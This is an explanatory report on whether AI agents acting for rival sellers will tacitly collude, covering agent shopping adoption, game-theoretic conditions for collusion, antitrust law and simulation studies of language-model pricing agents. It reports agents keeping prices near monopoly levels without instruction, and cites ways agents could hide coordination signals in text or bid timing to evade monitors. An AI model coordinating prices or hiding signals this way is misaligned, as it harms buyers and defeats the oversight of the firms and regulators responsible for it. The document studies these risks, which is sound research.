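# Will AI agents collude when they buy and sell from each other?

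## Agent-to-agent commerce and what counts as collusion in it

Agent-to-agent commerce is trade in which AI agents act for both the buyer and the seller. An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps, such as finding, negotiating and paying for a product. Collusion is coordination among firms that would otherwise compete, usually to keep prices up. Competition authorities have long pursued collusion among human managers, and have more recently looked at the pricing software that airlines, hotels and online shops use. Agents change the problem because the same kind of system can now set a seller's prices, haggle over them, and decide which seller gets the order.

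### A purchase with an agent on each side

An agent can order a dishwasher, whereas a chatbot can only recommend one. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), makes a similar distinction. It describes agents as systems that sense their environment, decide what to do next and then do it, up to making payments on the user's behalf.

Suppose a shopper wants a dishwasher for at most $600, delivered by Friday, and gives the task to a shopping agent, an AI agent that searches, bargains or buys for a consumer. The shopping agent reads the listings of a dozen shops and drops those that deliver too late. One remaining shop uses a seller agent, which sets prices or negotiates for a seller. The shopping agent asks it for a quote. The seller agent checks its stock, the shop's costs, rival shops' listed prices and the lowest price the shop allows, then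 offers $580. The shopping agent counters with $540 and mentions that another shop lists the same machine at $555. The seller agent then offers $550 with free delivery, and the shopping agent takes that offer to the shopper.

Current products keep a person most firmly involved at payment. In OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, the user checks the item, total and chosen card, then confirms with a face scan or fingerprint. The payment network then issues substitute credentials, so neither the shop nor the agent receives the real card number, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026). The merchant keeps control of the price.

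A shopping agent and a seller agent have opposed interests, so their haggling is ordinary bargaining. Collusion would arise between rival shops' seller agents, which watch one another's prices and compete for one sale after another. It could arise even if every customer were human. Shopping agents change how hard buyers push back and how much of the price-setting happens in private quotes that rival sellers cannot see.

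### How far this has spread

In March 2026, the CMA still described consumer shopping agents as early tools for searching, comparing and starting simple actions once the user confirmed. Businesses used agents mainly for bounded jobs such as customer service and refunds. On September 8, Meta released Muse in the US and Canada. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports from the company's earnings call that more than 10 million people had set one up by October 21, that shopping was the most common use, and that the average purchase exceeded $200.

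OpenAI's Dots, launched the same month, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On December 2 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and brought them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

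Agent orders are growing from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention firm's network of merchants, counted 197 times as many agent orders in the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order over the season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Agent orders are still a tiny share of all online shopping, and estimates of that share differ. The Chinese commentator 25号观察 (2026), in *美国黑五消费*, gives 0.4% of e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, while Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, gives one order in 6,150, or about 0.016%. The first estimate is also hard to reconcile with Forter's order sizes. If agent orders were more than twice as large as others, 0.4% of transactions would make up about 0.9% of value, not 0.2%. The figures probably come from different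 sets of merchants, and none of them supports a share as high as 1%.

People consult AI about purchases far more often than they let it buy. Manic reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose products, and Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% from a year earlier. Trust is one reason for the gap. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

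Trades with an agent on both sides are rarer still. In the week of November 23, only 20% of the agent orders that Forter saw went through a commerce protocol, a shared technical standard for reading offers, checking out and paying. Nearly all the others came from agents clicking through web pages that shops had built for people, where the price is posted and there is usually nobody to negotiate with. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for consumers' agents to deal with businesses' agents, Osmonbekov reported. Meta's finance chief expects uneven adoption because some businesses fear losing their customer relationships.

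Few companies supply the agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global AI agent market in May 2026, according to the French competition authority's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026). The trade news site PPC Land traces this estimate to the data firm Sensor Tower. It covers agents of every kind, including those that write text or code, and predates Meta's Muse. The ranking is different among shopping agents. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in Black Friday week, and xAI's Grok placed about 21% and ChatGPT about 18% the week before, according to *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026). These shares add up to roughly nine in ten orders for three suppliers, and only OpenAI is also among the authority's three.

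The same opinion said that agentic commerce, in which an agent automates all or part of a purchase, was not yet available in France. That is now partly out of date because Dots was released across the European Economic Area in December, though ChatGPT Wallet is still a US product. The Autorité de la concurrence's press release, *AI agents*, puts agents' share of traffic to e-commerce sites at under 5% and suggests it could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. It also reports a warning from the companies the authority consulted that algorithmic collusion could reach this market if agents start taking part in price negotiations.

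### Three prices and two kinds of collusion

Judging whether a price is too high requires a benchmark. The competitive price is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone in a single round, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit, as if a single firm owned them all. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive.

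Explicit collusion is coordination through an agreement that the parties communicate to each other, whether in person or by chat. Tacit collusion is coordination on prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate against a price cut by cutting their own prices.

An example shows how retaliation can substitute for an agreement. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit to supply. In each period, 100 buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 20 for it. They buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal.

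The competitive price here is 10. If both sellers charged the same higher price, either could cut its price by a cent and take all 100 buyers. At 10, neither seller gains by changing its price, because it would sell at a loss if it charged less and sell nothing if it charged more. At the monopoly price of 20, the sellers together earn 100 × (20 − 10) = 1,000 per period, or 500 each.

If the sellers competed for only one round, the price of 20 would not last, because a seller that charged 19.99 would serve everyone and earn about 1,000 instead of 500. But suppose they compete in every period, and each charges 20 until the other undercuts it, then charges 10 from then on. A seller that undercuts then earns about 1,000 once and nothing afterwards.

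Whether cheating pays depends on how much the seller cares about later profit. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a seller values the next period's profit against this period's. Holding the price at 20 is worth

500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500 / (1 − δ).

Cheating is worth 1,000 to a seller, and holding the price is worth 500 / (1 − δ), where δ is how much the seller values next period's profit relative to today's. Holding is at least as good when δ ≥ 0.5, so a seller that values next period's profit at least half as much as today's will hold the price.

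The general condition follows in the same way. Write C for the collusive profit per period, D for the one-time deviation profit and N for the profit at the competitive price. Colluding is worth C / (1 − δ). Deviating is worth D now and N in every later period, or D + δN / (1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

With the numbers above, this is (1,000 − 500) / (1,000 − 0) = 0.5. With n sellers, each one's share of the collusive profit is 1,000/n, but the profit from undercutting is still 1,000, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

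| Sellers | Collusive profit each | Lowest δ that sustains a price of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 333 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.90 |

This is the standard reason for expecting collusion in markets with few sellers. But the condition by itself is easy to meet. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a seller that reprices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999 from one day to the next, which would satisfy the inequality for thousands of sellers. Impatience therefore seldom keeps fast-moving online markets competitive, and the obstacles to collusion must mostly be things the example assumes away.

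Collusion also depends on how quickly sellers detect a price cut. In the example, each seller sees one at once. If a cheat goes unnoticed for k periods, the cheater collects 1,000 in each of them, and with two sellers the condition tightens to δᵏ ≥ 0.5. For a delay of two periods, δ must be at least 0.71. Posted prices that software can read every minute make detection nearly instant, while private discounts, like the one the dishwasher buyer's agent obtained, slow it down.

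The sellers also have to settle on a price. With two sellers, the threshold is 0.5 whether the common price is 20, 15 or 12, because the collusive profit and the reward for cheating shrink together. Charging 10 forever is also an equilibrium. The inequality shows which outcomes could last, but it doesn't show how sellers who never speak would arrive at the same one. Human managers have solved this problem by talking or by following a price leader. Much of the current disagreement among researchers is about whether agents have other ways to solve it, for instance because they run on the same underlying model.

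### Why economists look at the price and lawyers look for an agreement

Buyers in the example pay 1,000 more per period at a price of 20 than at 10, whether or not the sellers agreed to charge it. In most real markets, the higher price also causes some buyers to go without. Someone willing to pay 15 would buy at 10 but not at 20, and no seller gains what that buyer loses. Economists therefore worry about supracompetitive prices with or without an agreement.

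Whether a price is collusive in law depends mostly on how sellers arrived at it. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) explains that the main UK prohibition applies only to conduct that amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice" between businesses. US courts similarly allow sellers to watch and respond to one another's prices. A claimant must show something more, such as evidence of communication, or conduct that would make no business sense without coordination. A seller that sees a rival charging 20 and decides against a price war is making a sensible decision of its own. If a court forbade that, it would have to tell the seller what to charge instead, which is a practical reason for the courts' restraint.

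Collusion carried out through software can still be illegal. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had explicitly colluded by agreeing not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and using pricing software to carry out the agreement. The CMA also treats hub-and-spoke collusion, in which rivals coordinate through a common third party such as a pricing software firm, as something that may be illegal when sensitive information passes through the hub. The legal position is less clear when each firm separately adopts a program that follows price rises and punishes cuts, and less clear still when a system instructed only to maximise profit learns to do this on its own. In such cases the CMA can use a market investigation to remedy harm from coordination without proving any common understanding, whereas most other legal tools depend on showing an agreement.

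Language-model agents make the distinction even harder to apply because they can write to each other. If one seller agent tells another that it will hold its price as long as the other does, the exchange looks like an explicit agreement, even though the firms' managers may not have known about it. The CMA holds that businesses remain responsible for pricing decisions that their AI systems shape.

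A high price does not prove collusion. In 2017 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, described two booksellers whose programs each set a price based on the other's. One roughly matched its rival's price and the other added 27%. The price of a textbook reached 23 million dollars, and it did not sell. Neither seller gained, and neither program was keeping its price high for fear of retaliation. A price above cost does not prove collusion either. When products differ, some customers will stay with a seller that charges a little more, so even the competitive price is above cost. A finding of collusion needs evidence about what happens after a price cut. Researchers can get this evidence in simulations by forcing a cut, but real markets rarely provide it.

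### Three views of where the harm will come from

On one view, agents collude by default, because a capable agent that is told to maximise profit and can see its rivals' prices will work out that a price war hurts every seller, including the firm it serves. The CMA cites market simulations by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which pricing agents built on language models moved to prices above the competitive level.

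Others argue that such collusion is fragile, and that the simulations make it look more robust than it is because they use a few similar sellers and steady conditions. The same CMA post cites Keppo and colleagues, who find that a larger and more diverse set of agents can reduce the risk.

A third group expects the larger harm to come from the companies that supply the agents. Colville (2026) argues in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that a dominant supplier could charge merchants excessive commissions and steer purchases towards partners and advertisers. Meta already plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps to complete. In the two-seller example, if the supplier took 5 on every sale, the competitive price would rise from 10 to 15, and buyers would pay 500 more per period even though no seller had colluded.

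These views can all be true of different markets, but they disagree on facts that researchers can check. The first two disagree about whether a shared foundation model (the general-purpose model on which many different agents are built) leads rival sellers to the same high price, whether agents that can talk keep their agreements, and whether they divide up products or customers instead of fixing a price. They also disagree about shopping agents, which might bargain hard and compare every offer, making undercutting more rewarding, or might concede too easily. The third view depends on whom those shopping agents really serve and who controls the protocols through which they buy.

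## The view that agents will collude without being told to

People who hold this view think agents will collude even if sellers only tell them to maximise long-run profit, because an agent that records how rivals responded to its last price cut can learn that undercutting does not pay. They argue that in a market with few sellers, avoiding such cuts is simply competent pricing and requires no ill will from the firm.

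### Collusion as a multi-agent risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Markets are the standard example of collusion. Making agents better at cooperating would reduce miscoordination and conflict, but it could make collusion easier.

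The same report lists seven risk factors behind these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquiring goals or abilities that no member has alone) and weak security. Selection pressures matter most for prices. If firms keep whichever pricing agent earns the most, and agents that avoid price wars earn more, firms will end up with such agents even if nobody set out to collude. Lack of trust between agents is a problem in most settings, but here it protects buyers by making collusion harder.

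Hammond and colleagues argue that AI systems in markets can collude against their developers' intentions because they may learn that collusion is profitable. The collusion would be hard to detect, they argue, because the systems can act quickly and subtly. They expect the risk to grow because firms have much to gain from deploying more advanced systems, but they concede that most of the research available in early 2025 was speculative or confined to simple settings.

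Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast economy of agents to emerge by default, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They foresee "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants bargain far faster than people can follow, much as trading programs do in share markets. Their chief concerns are sudden crashes and a widening gap between users with stronger and weaker agents. Their point about oversight also applies to pricing, since no manager can review each decision if agents make thousands in an instant.

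*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways AI agents can collude. They can send each other open messages, respond to each other's actions without exchanging messages, or hide signals in ordinary text or in the timing of bids. Open messages are the easiest to monitor, but training agents to satisfy the monitor could push them towards the other two.

Lawyers usually start from four scenarios that Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke developed in 2016 and 2017, before language-model agents existed. The CMA restated the scenarios in March 2026.

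| Scenario | What the sellers do | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Classic collusion | Agree to fix prices | Carries out, monitors and enforces the agreement |
| Hub and spoke | Use the same algorithm or data hub | Passes sensitive information between rivals, or recommends or sets their prices |
| Predictable agent | Each adopt a program that reacts predictably to the market | Follows price rises and punishes cuts |
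| Autonomous systems | Each tell a system to maximise profit | Learns to coordinate although nobody intended it |

The sellers play a smaller part in the coordination in each successive row of the table. This section is about the last row, autonomous systems. Language models make that row harder to separate from the one above, because a firm can build a predictable agent just by writing "match our rivals' price rises" into its instructions. The CMA treats autonomous collusion as possible and says the research has "no overall consensus".

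### Two agents and 300 rounds

The main experiment tests the last scenario directly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of language-model agents set prices against each other for 300 periods. The August 2026 version includes a rerun on a newer model.

Each agent works for one of two firms, whose products are similar but not identical and cost 1 per unit to supply. Both agents choose their prices at the same time. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

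q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

Each exponential measures how attractive a product is at its price, and the 1 stands for buying neither. The 0.25 reflects how different the products are, and buyers would switch more readily if it were smaller. So a firm that undercuts its rival wins many of the rival's customers but not all of them, unlike in the earlier two-seller example.

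The competitive price in this market is 1.47, at which each firm sells about 47 units and earns 22.29 per period. At the monopoly price of 1.92, each sells about 36 units and earns 33.75. By the same formula, a firm that cut its price to about 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.92 would earn more in that period, about 41. With these profits, the earlier condition, δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N), gives a threshold of about 0.39. If a price cut led both firms to charge the competitive price from then on, any seller that valued next period's profit at more than about two-fifths of today's would do better to keep the monopoly price.

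Fish and colleagues gave each agent its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of up to 100 past periods showing both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. They did not tell the agents the demand formula or that the rival was also a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so each agent maintained two files, one for plans and one for insights. Every period it read the files, wrote down its observations, rewrote both files and set a price. In a separate test with a single seller, GPT-4 settled on the profit-maximising price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them between periods.

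The researchers compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the "top priority" and included an instruction to explore many pricing strategies. The profit prompt also repeated the profit goal and ruled out anything that would undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt instead allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

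They did the main runs in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. They ran each prompt 21 times, giving both firms the same prompt. In February 2026 they repeated the profit prompt 21 times with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The results below cover the last 50 periods.

| | Average price | Average profit per firm |
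|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-4, profit prompt | Higher still, in some runs above 1.92 | Close to 33.75 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 |

Prices were well above the competitive level under both prompts. Even when explicitly reminded that lower prices sell more, the GPT-4 agents settled on prices almost halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The result also held when demand fluctuated at random and when one firm had a better product. Similar agents in a simulated auction kept their bids down under one of two prompts.

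GPT-5.2's average price, 1.79, was about 70% of the way to the monopoly price, but its average profit, 27.19, was only 43% of the way to the monopoly profit. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every period, each would have earned about 32.5, so prices must have varied considerably between the two firms, between runs or over time. GPT-5.2 charged high prices but did not coordinate on them as profitably as GPT-4 had with the same prompt.

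### Why the agents avoided cutting prices

High prices alone do not prove collusion, so Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans for signs that the agents kept prices high because they feared retaliation. Only 239 sentences mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

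A model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, so the researchers also tested whether such sentences changed prices. They reset each completed GPT-4 run to each period from the 2nd to the 13th and replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence, such as a plan to avoid drastic price drops that could start a price war. Three different sentences, 42 runs, two agents per run and 12 starting points gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

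On average, the agents charged 0.039 more after the change, about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost. The increase was 0.058 in runs with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 in runs with the profit prompt, perhaps because agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars. Erasing the old notes might have moved prices by itself, but prices fell by 0.038 when the researchers planted sentences about undercutting in the same way, so the content of the sentences mattered. The effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so worry about a price war explains only part of why prices were high.

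The agents also retaliated, but mildly. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both firms' prices in the previous period. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profit prompt cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period. If the rival kept its price down, the agent's cut would grow to about 2 cents. With the undercutting prompt, the immediate response was about a fifth as large.

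Retaliation this weak would not deter a seller that understood it. If a firm cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there, and the estimated response held for a cut that large, the rival would lower its price by only about 5 cents. The firm would then earn about 39 per period instead of 33.75. The estimates come from ordinary price movements late in the runs, and the agents might have reacted more strongly to a sudden large cut. Still, there is better evidence that the agents expected a price war than that they would have fought one.

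### Faster than the earlier pricing programs

Economists had already seen software learn to keep prices high, but much more slowly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an entry for each combination of recent prices and the price it could charge next. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from that choice. After every period, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

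new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period).

Here w is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to the latest experience. The program occasionally tries a random price so that it does not settle too early on a poor one.

The programs in Calvano and colleagues' study typically reached prices somewhat below the monopoly level and far above the competitive level. They punished a price cut for a limited time and then gradually returned to the old price, a clearer pattern of retaliation than the language-model agents showed. With three or four firms, prices were lower but still well above the competitive level. The programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, because they updated only one entry at a time.

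Fish and colleagues used the same demand model and ended every run after 300 periods. For a shop that changes its prices once a day, 300 periods is about ten months, while 300,000 periods is more than 800 years. For a shop that reprices every minute, the figures are five hours and about seven months. The Q-learning programs began raising prices long before they finished learning, so the gap is smaller in practice. The language models had also already learned much of what they needed from text, in training that the developer paid for.

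Proponents think this removes a standard reason not to worry about collusion. Sceptics had doubted that firms would use Q-learning to set prices, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can exploit it. But a shop can start using a language model on the day it decides to.

### Why holders expect it to get worse

In this argument, scale means that agents set prices in more markets. It doesn't mean more sellers in each market, which would make collusion harder. Firms have begun to adopt AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues cite evidence that AI jobs have grown more than tenfold as a share of all pricing jobs since 2010. They name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, as recent adopters of generative AI for pricing. This doesn't show that those firms' prices are collusive, but it does make the question relevant to real markets as well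 as laboratory experiments.

Better memory and reasoning could also help agents coordinate. Ghaemi argues in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* that an agent that can recall past price wars may respond by adopting a standing rule never to go below a certain price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) cites earlier findings that models weaker than GPT-4 struggled to collude tacitly, and that GPT-4 managed it only with written notes. Developers have since made memory a standard part of agents.

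But the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 don't show collusion rising steadily with capability, since the newer model earned less with the same prompt. A stronger model may be better at sustaining a high price, but also better at noticing when a rival's high price is profitable to undercut. Still, the rerun shows that two years of progress had not eliminated the problem.

Fish and colleagues also suggest that antitrust enforcement could inadvertently teach models to collude. Models learn from public text, which includes court cases and research papers about collusion. As agents cause more such cases, later models will be trained on more descriptions of how sellers keep prices high. They offer this as a conjecture, because researchers cannot yet trace a model's pricing habits to particular documents. If many sellers build on the same model, all their agents would share any such habit.

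### The objection that it depends on the prompt

Critics can point out that a few sentences in the instructions changed GPT-4's prices substantially, and that a firm could choose different sentences. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) supports this argument with its finding that an explicit instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to between 1.03 and 1.05, close to cost and below the competitive price.

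Fish and colleagues reply that the wording in their prompts is the kind an honest firm would use. A merchant who wants only good profits has no reason to suspect an instruction to maximise them. Asking the model would not help either, because ChatGPT said no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion. Both of their prompts also produced prices above the competitive level, so the choice between them affected only how far above that level prices rose.

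Instructions that firms consider safe may even be more likely to lead to collusion. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) tested two firms' agents, both running on Google's Gemini, that decided how much of two products to make. Agents given instructions about efficiency had divided the products between the firms, one each, after two rounds, while agents told to dominate and undercut the competitor had only partly done so after five. Ten rounds per prompt are too few to establish a general rule, but Jain and Kiran are surely right that companies will write "maximise revenue" or "optimise inventory" far more often than "attack your competitor".

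Telling agents in the prompt not to collude does not yet reliably stop them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that tacit collusion persisted despite such an instruction, while *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports the opposite. Where the instruction did work, it removed nearly all of the sellers' margin, so a firm whose agent began selling close to cost would probably rewrite the instruction.

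Firms will also adjust their prompts according to results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a study in which software refined the agents' prompts automatically. The agents came to hold prices close to the monopoly level without any agreement, and the approach also worked in markets for which the prompts had not been tuned. If sellers tune their prompts for profit in this way, they could arrive at collusive wording without recognising it. But what each seller measures its prompt against also matters. When Fish and colleagues gave one firm the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutter earned more than its rival.

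## The view that collusion among agents is fragile

Sceptics accept that two copies of one model can keep prices high in a simulation, but they doubt that shops using different tools could do the same. Tacit collusion requires every seller to care about later profit, notice rivals' price cuts and recognise a high price as an invitation to match it. Researchers who pair identical agents build most of these conditions into the simulated market. Real firms choose their own models, goals and data, and sceptics expect some of those differences to disrupt collusion.

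### One impatient or poorly informed seller

The condition for colluding, δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N), applies to each seller separately. If one seller does not meet it, the high price cannot last, however patient the others are. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan, starts from this point and extends the condition to sellers that do not always see a rival's price.

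Suppose the rival notices a price cut with probability ρ. If it notices, both sellers charge the competitive price from then on. If it doesn't, they carry on colluding. Holding the price is at least as good as cutting it once when

C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δ × [ρN + (1 − ρ)C] / (1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (D − C) / [D − C + ρ(C − N)].

In the earlier example with two sellers, C is 500, D is 1,000 and N is 0, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ). The threshold is 0.50 if the rival always notices a price cut, 0.67 if it notices half the time and 0.91 if it notices one time in ten. Poor data makes collusion harder. But a shop that reprices daily, with a discount factor near 0.9999, would pass even the last threshold, so it is unclear from the theory whether realistic differences in how often rivals notice cuts matter.

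### Changing one difference at a time

Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents built on a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose weights anyone can download. The agents sold in the same simulated market that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price with two sellers is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. In each period, an agent read its cost, its discount factor, its previous plan and up to 100 periods of prices, sales and profits. It then set a price and wrote its reasons and a new plan.

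The researchers gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts and myopic agents a discount factor of 0, which meant that only the current period counted for myopic agents. They ran each combination ten times. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase over 1.47 | Periods until prices settled |
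|---|---|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | About 0% | 159 |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient agent, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One agent that sees its rival's prices, one that doesn't | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Patient agent and a fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
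| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | Never |
| Patient 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter agents | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

The myopic pair settled at the competitive price, so these agents could compete when their instructions gave them no reason not to. The patient pair's price was nearly three-quarters of the way from there to the monopoly price.

Unequal patience cut the price increase by more than half, and unequal data cut it by about two-thirds. In a typical run with unequal data, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The better-informed agent tried 1.65, got no response and settled at 1.55, close to the price that would earn it the most in a single period against a rival charging 1.60. Some of the increase remained in both cases, although in theory one myopic seller should have brought the price down to 1.47.

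The results for larger markets need a correction because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with 1.47, but the competitive price falls as more sellers join. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) puts it at 1.37 for three sellers, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) puts it at 1.33 for four. The same demand formula gives about 1.31 for five.

| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Increase over competitive price | Share of the way to monopoly price |
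|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 26% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price, and four priced as far above their competitive price as two did. The figure for five is also a low estimate, because Keppo and colleagues reported the final price of the lowest-priced seller whenever a market did not settle. Collusion still weakens beyond three sellers, and adding sellers makes agreement much slower, but five sellers' prices did not fall to the competitive level within 1,000 periods.

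### Why a smaller model can follow but a Q-learning program cannot

Pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly changed the price. Both agents were patient and both saw all prices, so neither of the theory's obstacles applied. The gap in ability also gave them a way to choose a price. In a typical run, the larger model kept its price around 1.82 for the first 344 periods, and its output mentioned avoiding a price war 97 times. The smaller one changed its price 83 times, compared with 48 for the larger, and gradually moved towards its rival's level. Once it had committed to a range of 1.80 to 1.85, the larger model went slightly below that range, to 1.75, and the arrangement survived. This pair took more than twice as long to settle as two equal agents.

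Q-learning programs stopped prices from settling. Keppo and colleagues first trained two such programs against each other until their preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, then matched one with a language-model agent. The agent held its price at 1.59 to encourage cooperation, but the program only looks up recent prices in its table, so it could not interpret this as an offer. It kept jumping between prices, and the agent eventually matched it at 1.51.

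For programs that keep learning, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Q-learning needs far more than 1,000 periods. The Q-learning program also tried random prices, with a probability that started at 1 and shrank by 0.4% per period. If that schedule restarted with each match, about a quarter of its prices were random, and few rivals could have settled on a price with it.

### The check with a second model

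Keppo and colleagues repeated the main tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, 57% above the competitive price. The pair with unequal patience charged 2.00 (36% above), and the pair with unequal data charged 2.09 (42% above). The researchers say this supports their main finding because both differences lowered the price.

Profits suggest the opposite, since a price of 2.31 is above the monopoly price of 1.92 and too high even for a cartel. The demand formula implies that two firms earn about 24 each if both charge 2.31, barely more than the competitive profit of 22.3, and about 33 each if both charge 2.00, close to the monopoly profit of 33.75. The differences between sellers therefore moved GPT-5-mini's prices closer to what a profit-maximizing cartel would choose.

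The myopic GPT-5-mini pair instead priced too low. It charged 1.05, though an agent interested only in that period's profit would have earned about three times as much at 1.33. So this model missed the competitive price by a wide margin even with no reason to collude.

In the same tests, as noted earlier, an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices almost to cost for three of the four GPT-5-mini pairs. For the fourth pair, which had unequal data, the price fell only to 1.44, just under the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues concede that authorities could not easily check whether a firm had added such an instruction.

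### Models that undercut each other

The choice of model may matter more than any difference between the sellers. Lee and Park put copies of nine models into the same market for 300 periods, with six or ten runs per model. They measured collusion by profit, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. The averages below combine runs that used a prompt about long-run profit with runs whose prompt added a reminder that lower prices may increase sales.

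| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | Not tested |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

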